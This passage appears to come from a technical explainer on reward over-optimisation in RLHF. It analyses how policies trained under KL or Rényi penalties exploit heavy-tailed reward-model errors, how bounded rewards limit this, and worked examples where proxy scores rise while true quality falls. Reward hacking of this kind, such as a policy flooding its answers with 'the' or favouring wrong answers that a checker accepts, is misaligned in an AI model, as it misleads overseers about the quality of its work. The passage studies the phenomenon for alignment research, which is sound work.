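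Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also ran an automated search for inputs that Starling scores highly. The best input scored only two or three points above the average, and the chat model would almost never have written it. A policy that produced this input 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of average reward at a KL divergence of 13.35. At the same divergence, a policy could instead give only answers from the top 1 in 630,000 of the reference model's answers.

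The experiments therefore didn't show the danger in these models. However, the search covered only a small part of the possible inputs, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also observe that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

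### Training with artificial heavy tails

To produce the failure in training, Kwa and colleagues added a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a reward model's scores. They trained a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO and adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the policy used "the" more than usual but still wrote reasonable text. Later it filled its answers with the word, and its reward passed one billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

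Zhang and colleagues made the tails heavier without changing the order of any two answers. They raised the size of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, so a score of 2 became 256 at a power of 8. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and used a stronger reward model to judge its answers. Under a KL penalty, the scores it gave first rose and then collapsed. The powers also made large scores larger relative to the penalty, so the shape of the tail may not be the only cause of the collapse.

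The collapse didn't occur when they replaced the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α:

1/(α − 1) × log(average of (π/π_ref)^(α − 1) over the policy's answers)

For α above 1, the Rényi divergence puts more weight than the KL divergence on answers whose probability has risen by a large factor. The policy in the last row of the table has a KL divergence of 0.003 but an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 18. Zhang and colleagues used the same β for both penalties, and for α above 1 the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

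They also trained a policy to find inputs that a larger reward model overrates. The reward model's scores developed a heavier upper tail under the KL penalty than under the Rényi penalty. Light tails on ordinary answers therefore don't guarantee light tails on the answers an optimiser can reach.

### Why a bounded reward prevents this failure

Let u be a reward between 0 and 1. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(u/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of e^(u/β) over the reference model's answers. The numerator is at most e^(1/β), and Z(x) is at least 1 because it is an average of numbers that are all at least 1. So no answer's probability can rise by a factor of more than e^(1/β). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of e^(u/β)/Z(x) over the policy's answers, so it is at most 1/β.

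The limit on the KL divergence also applies to a policy that isn't optimal, as long as it does at least as well as the reference model on reward minus penalty. Its gain in average reward must then be at least β times its KL divergence. The gain can't exceed 1, so the divergence can't exceed 1/β. For Preference as Reward, the reference model's average reward is 0.5, so the gain can't exceed 0.5 and the limit falls to 1/(2β).

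When β is above 1/8, the optimal policy's KL divergence has a tighter limit of 1/(8β²). As 1/β increases, the divergence grows at a rate of 1/β times the variance of the reward. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so integrating the rate from 1/β = 0 gives this limit.

| β | Largest factor, e^(1/β) | KL limit, 1/β | KL limit, 1/(8β²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 1 | 0.125 |
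| 0.1 | 22,026 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 0.005 | 7 × 10^86 | 200 | 5,000 |

At β = 0.1, the limit on single answers gives little protection. Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores that answer 1 and everything else 0. The optimal policy then gives the bad answer 69% of the time. If everything else scores 0.5, the share is 1.5%. At β = 1, the share is below 0.03% in both cases. The main Preference as Reward experiments use the smallest β in the table, at which the limit on single answers has no practical effect.

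The bound guarantees that a small change in the policy can raise the average reward only slightly. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of d can change the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 by at most √(d/2). A divergence of 0.02 can therefore raise the average reward by at most 0.1, whereas in the heavy-tailed example it raised the average score by 2,000 points. This failure depends on extremely high scores, so a reward with only a ceiling, such as the log-sigmoid, also prevents it.

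### Bounding the average doesn't help

The limit must apply to each answer before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider a developer who instead applies a sigmoid to the policy's average score:

maximise: σ(average of r) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

This objective can't exceed 1, and the policy in the last row of the heavy-tailed table nearly reaches 1. Its average score is 20,002, so the sigmoid of that average is almost exactly 1, and its KL divergence is only 0.003. Any policy near the maximum must have a KL divergence near zero, so its true quality stays close to the reference model's.

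By contrast, applying the sigmoid to each answer's score limits the rise in average reward to about 0.0001, because the policy changes about one answer in 10,000 and each change adds at most 1 to the reward.

Capping the KL divergence isn't a reliable remedy either. The policy can still raise its average score by making rare errors more extreme, which adds little divergence. Kwa and colleagues expect the policy to use its limited divergence for these errors rather than to improve true quality, though they argue this from a simple model and don't prove it.

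### Over-optimising a bounded score

Bounding the reward doesn't change which answer scores highest. If the reward model gives a wrong answer 0.99 and a correct one 0.90, training still favours the wrong answer. With β = 0.01, the difference of 0.09 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by e^9, or about 8,100. *GARDO* (2025) describes the same effect in image generators.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a calculation with five possible answers to show how true quality can rise and then fall under a bounded reward. Both the true quality and the proxy, the score used for training, lie between 0 and 1.

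| Answer | Reference probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy ranks the first three answers correctly but overrates d and e, which the reference model rarely produces. The formula for the optimal policy gives these averages at different values of β.

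| β | Average proxy score | Average true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.415 | 0.06 |
| 0.167 | 0.785 | 0.666 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.856 | 0.616 | 1.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.923 | 0.398 | 2.66 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 5.30 |

At first, the policy mostly moves from a to the better answers b and c. As β falls further, it moves to d and e, so true quality declines while the proxy score keeps rising. The KL divergence is far below 1/β throughout, so staying within that limit doesn't show that true quality is still improving.

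Even with a KL penalty, true quality doesn't always improve at first. Wahi's second proxy gives a score of 0.90 to answer a, which is both the worst answer and the most common. True quality falls from the start, to 0.281 at β = 1 and 0.150 at β = 0.1, because the proxy's error affects half of the reference model's answers rather than a rare few.

Sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one leads to the same problem. Under the first proxy, true quality peaks at 0.680 with eight answers and falls to 0.290, below the reference model's level, with 100. Squashing the scores wouldn't change these results.

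Wahi also limits how much the average gap between the proxy and true quality can change. If the proxy's error lies in an interval of width M, a KL divergence of d can change the average error by at most M√(d/2). When both scores are between 0 and 1, M is at most 2, so guaranteeing a change of no more than 0.1 without knowing more about the errors requires a divergence of 0.005 or less. A β of 5 is enough to ensure this, but it also prevents any answer's probability from rising by more than 22%. At a divergence of 2 or more, the limit is too loose to rule anything out.

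Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) also conclude in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak, in a setting where the true reward has a fixed range. They study preference data that barely cover some answers, so the reward model can be badly wrong about those answers. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than the KL divergence when a few answers become far more likely. With this penalty, their guarantee of matching a good policy requires the data to cover that policy, but not every policy that training might reach.

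### Rewards of 0 or 1

With a reward of 0 or 1, a wrong answer can tie with a correct one but can't outscore it. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) analyses a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of all accepted answers to a prompt by the same factor, so the share of wrong answers among them stays the same. For example, if the reference model gives a correct answer 20% of the time and an accepted wrong one 5% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 raises the first to about 80% and the second to about 20%, so a fifth of the accepted answers are still wrong.

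Actual training can change that share, because an update on one prompt also affects the model's answers to others. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. At the start, an average of 12.8% of accepted answers per prompt were wrong. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer on each prompt, the share fell to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on every prompt, the share ended at 16.0%, though results varied widely between runs. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by about 60 percentage points. When each prompt had its own parameters, the number of prompts sharing the same accepted wrong answer made almost no difference.

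Developers also often train on such rewards with little or no KL penalty. As β approaches 0, the bounds e^(1/β) and 1/β grow to infinity, so a reward between 0 and 1 no longer guarantees that the policy stays near the reference model.

### When true quality has no ceiling

If true quality can keep rising, bounding the reward also limits how much training can improve it. In the example with independent normal errors, the unbounded reward raised true quality by 40 at β = 0.1, with a KL divergence of 250. A reward between 0 and 1 limits the divergence to 10. True quality has a standard deviation of 2 in this example, so it can then rise by at most 2 × √20, or about 8.9. Lowering β lets the policy move further from the reference model but doesn't undo saturation.

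Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so clipping the agent's profits to a fixed interval would remove its incentive to consider huge gains or losses. Suppose the interval runs from −1 to 1. A strategy that always earns 0.5 gets an average reward of 0.5. A strategy that earns 2 in 99% of cases and loses 1,000 in the rest gets a higher average reward, 0.98, although it loses 8.02 on average.
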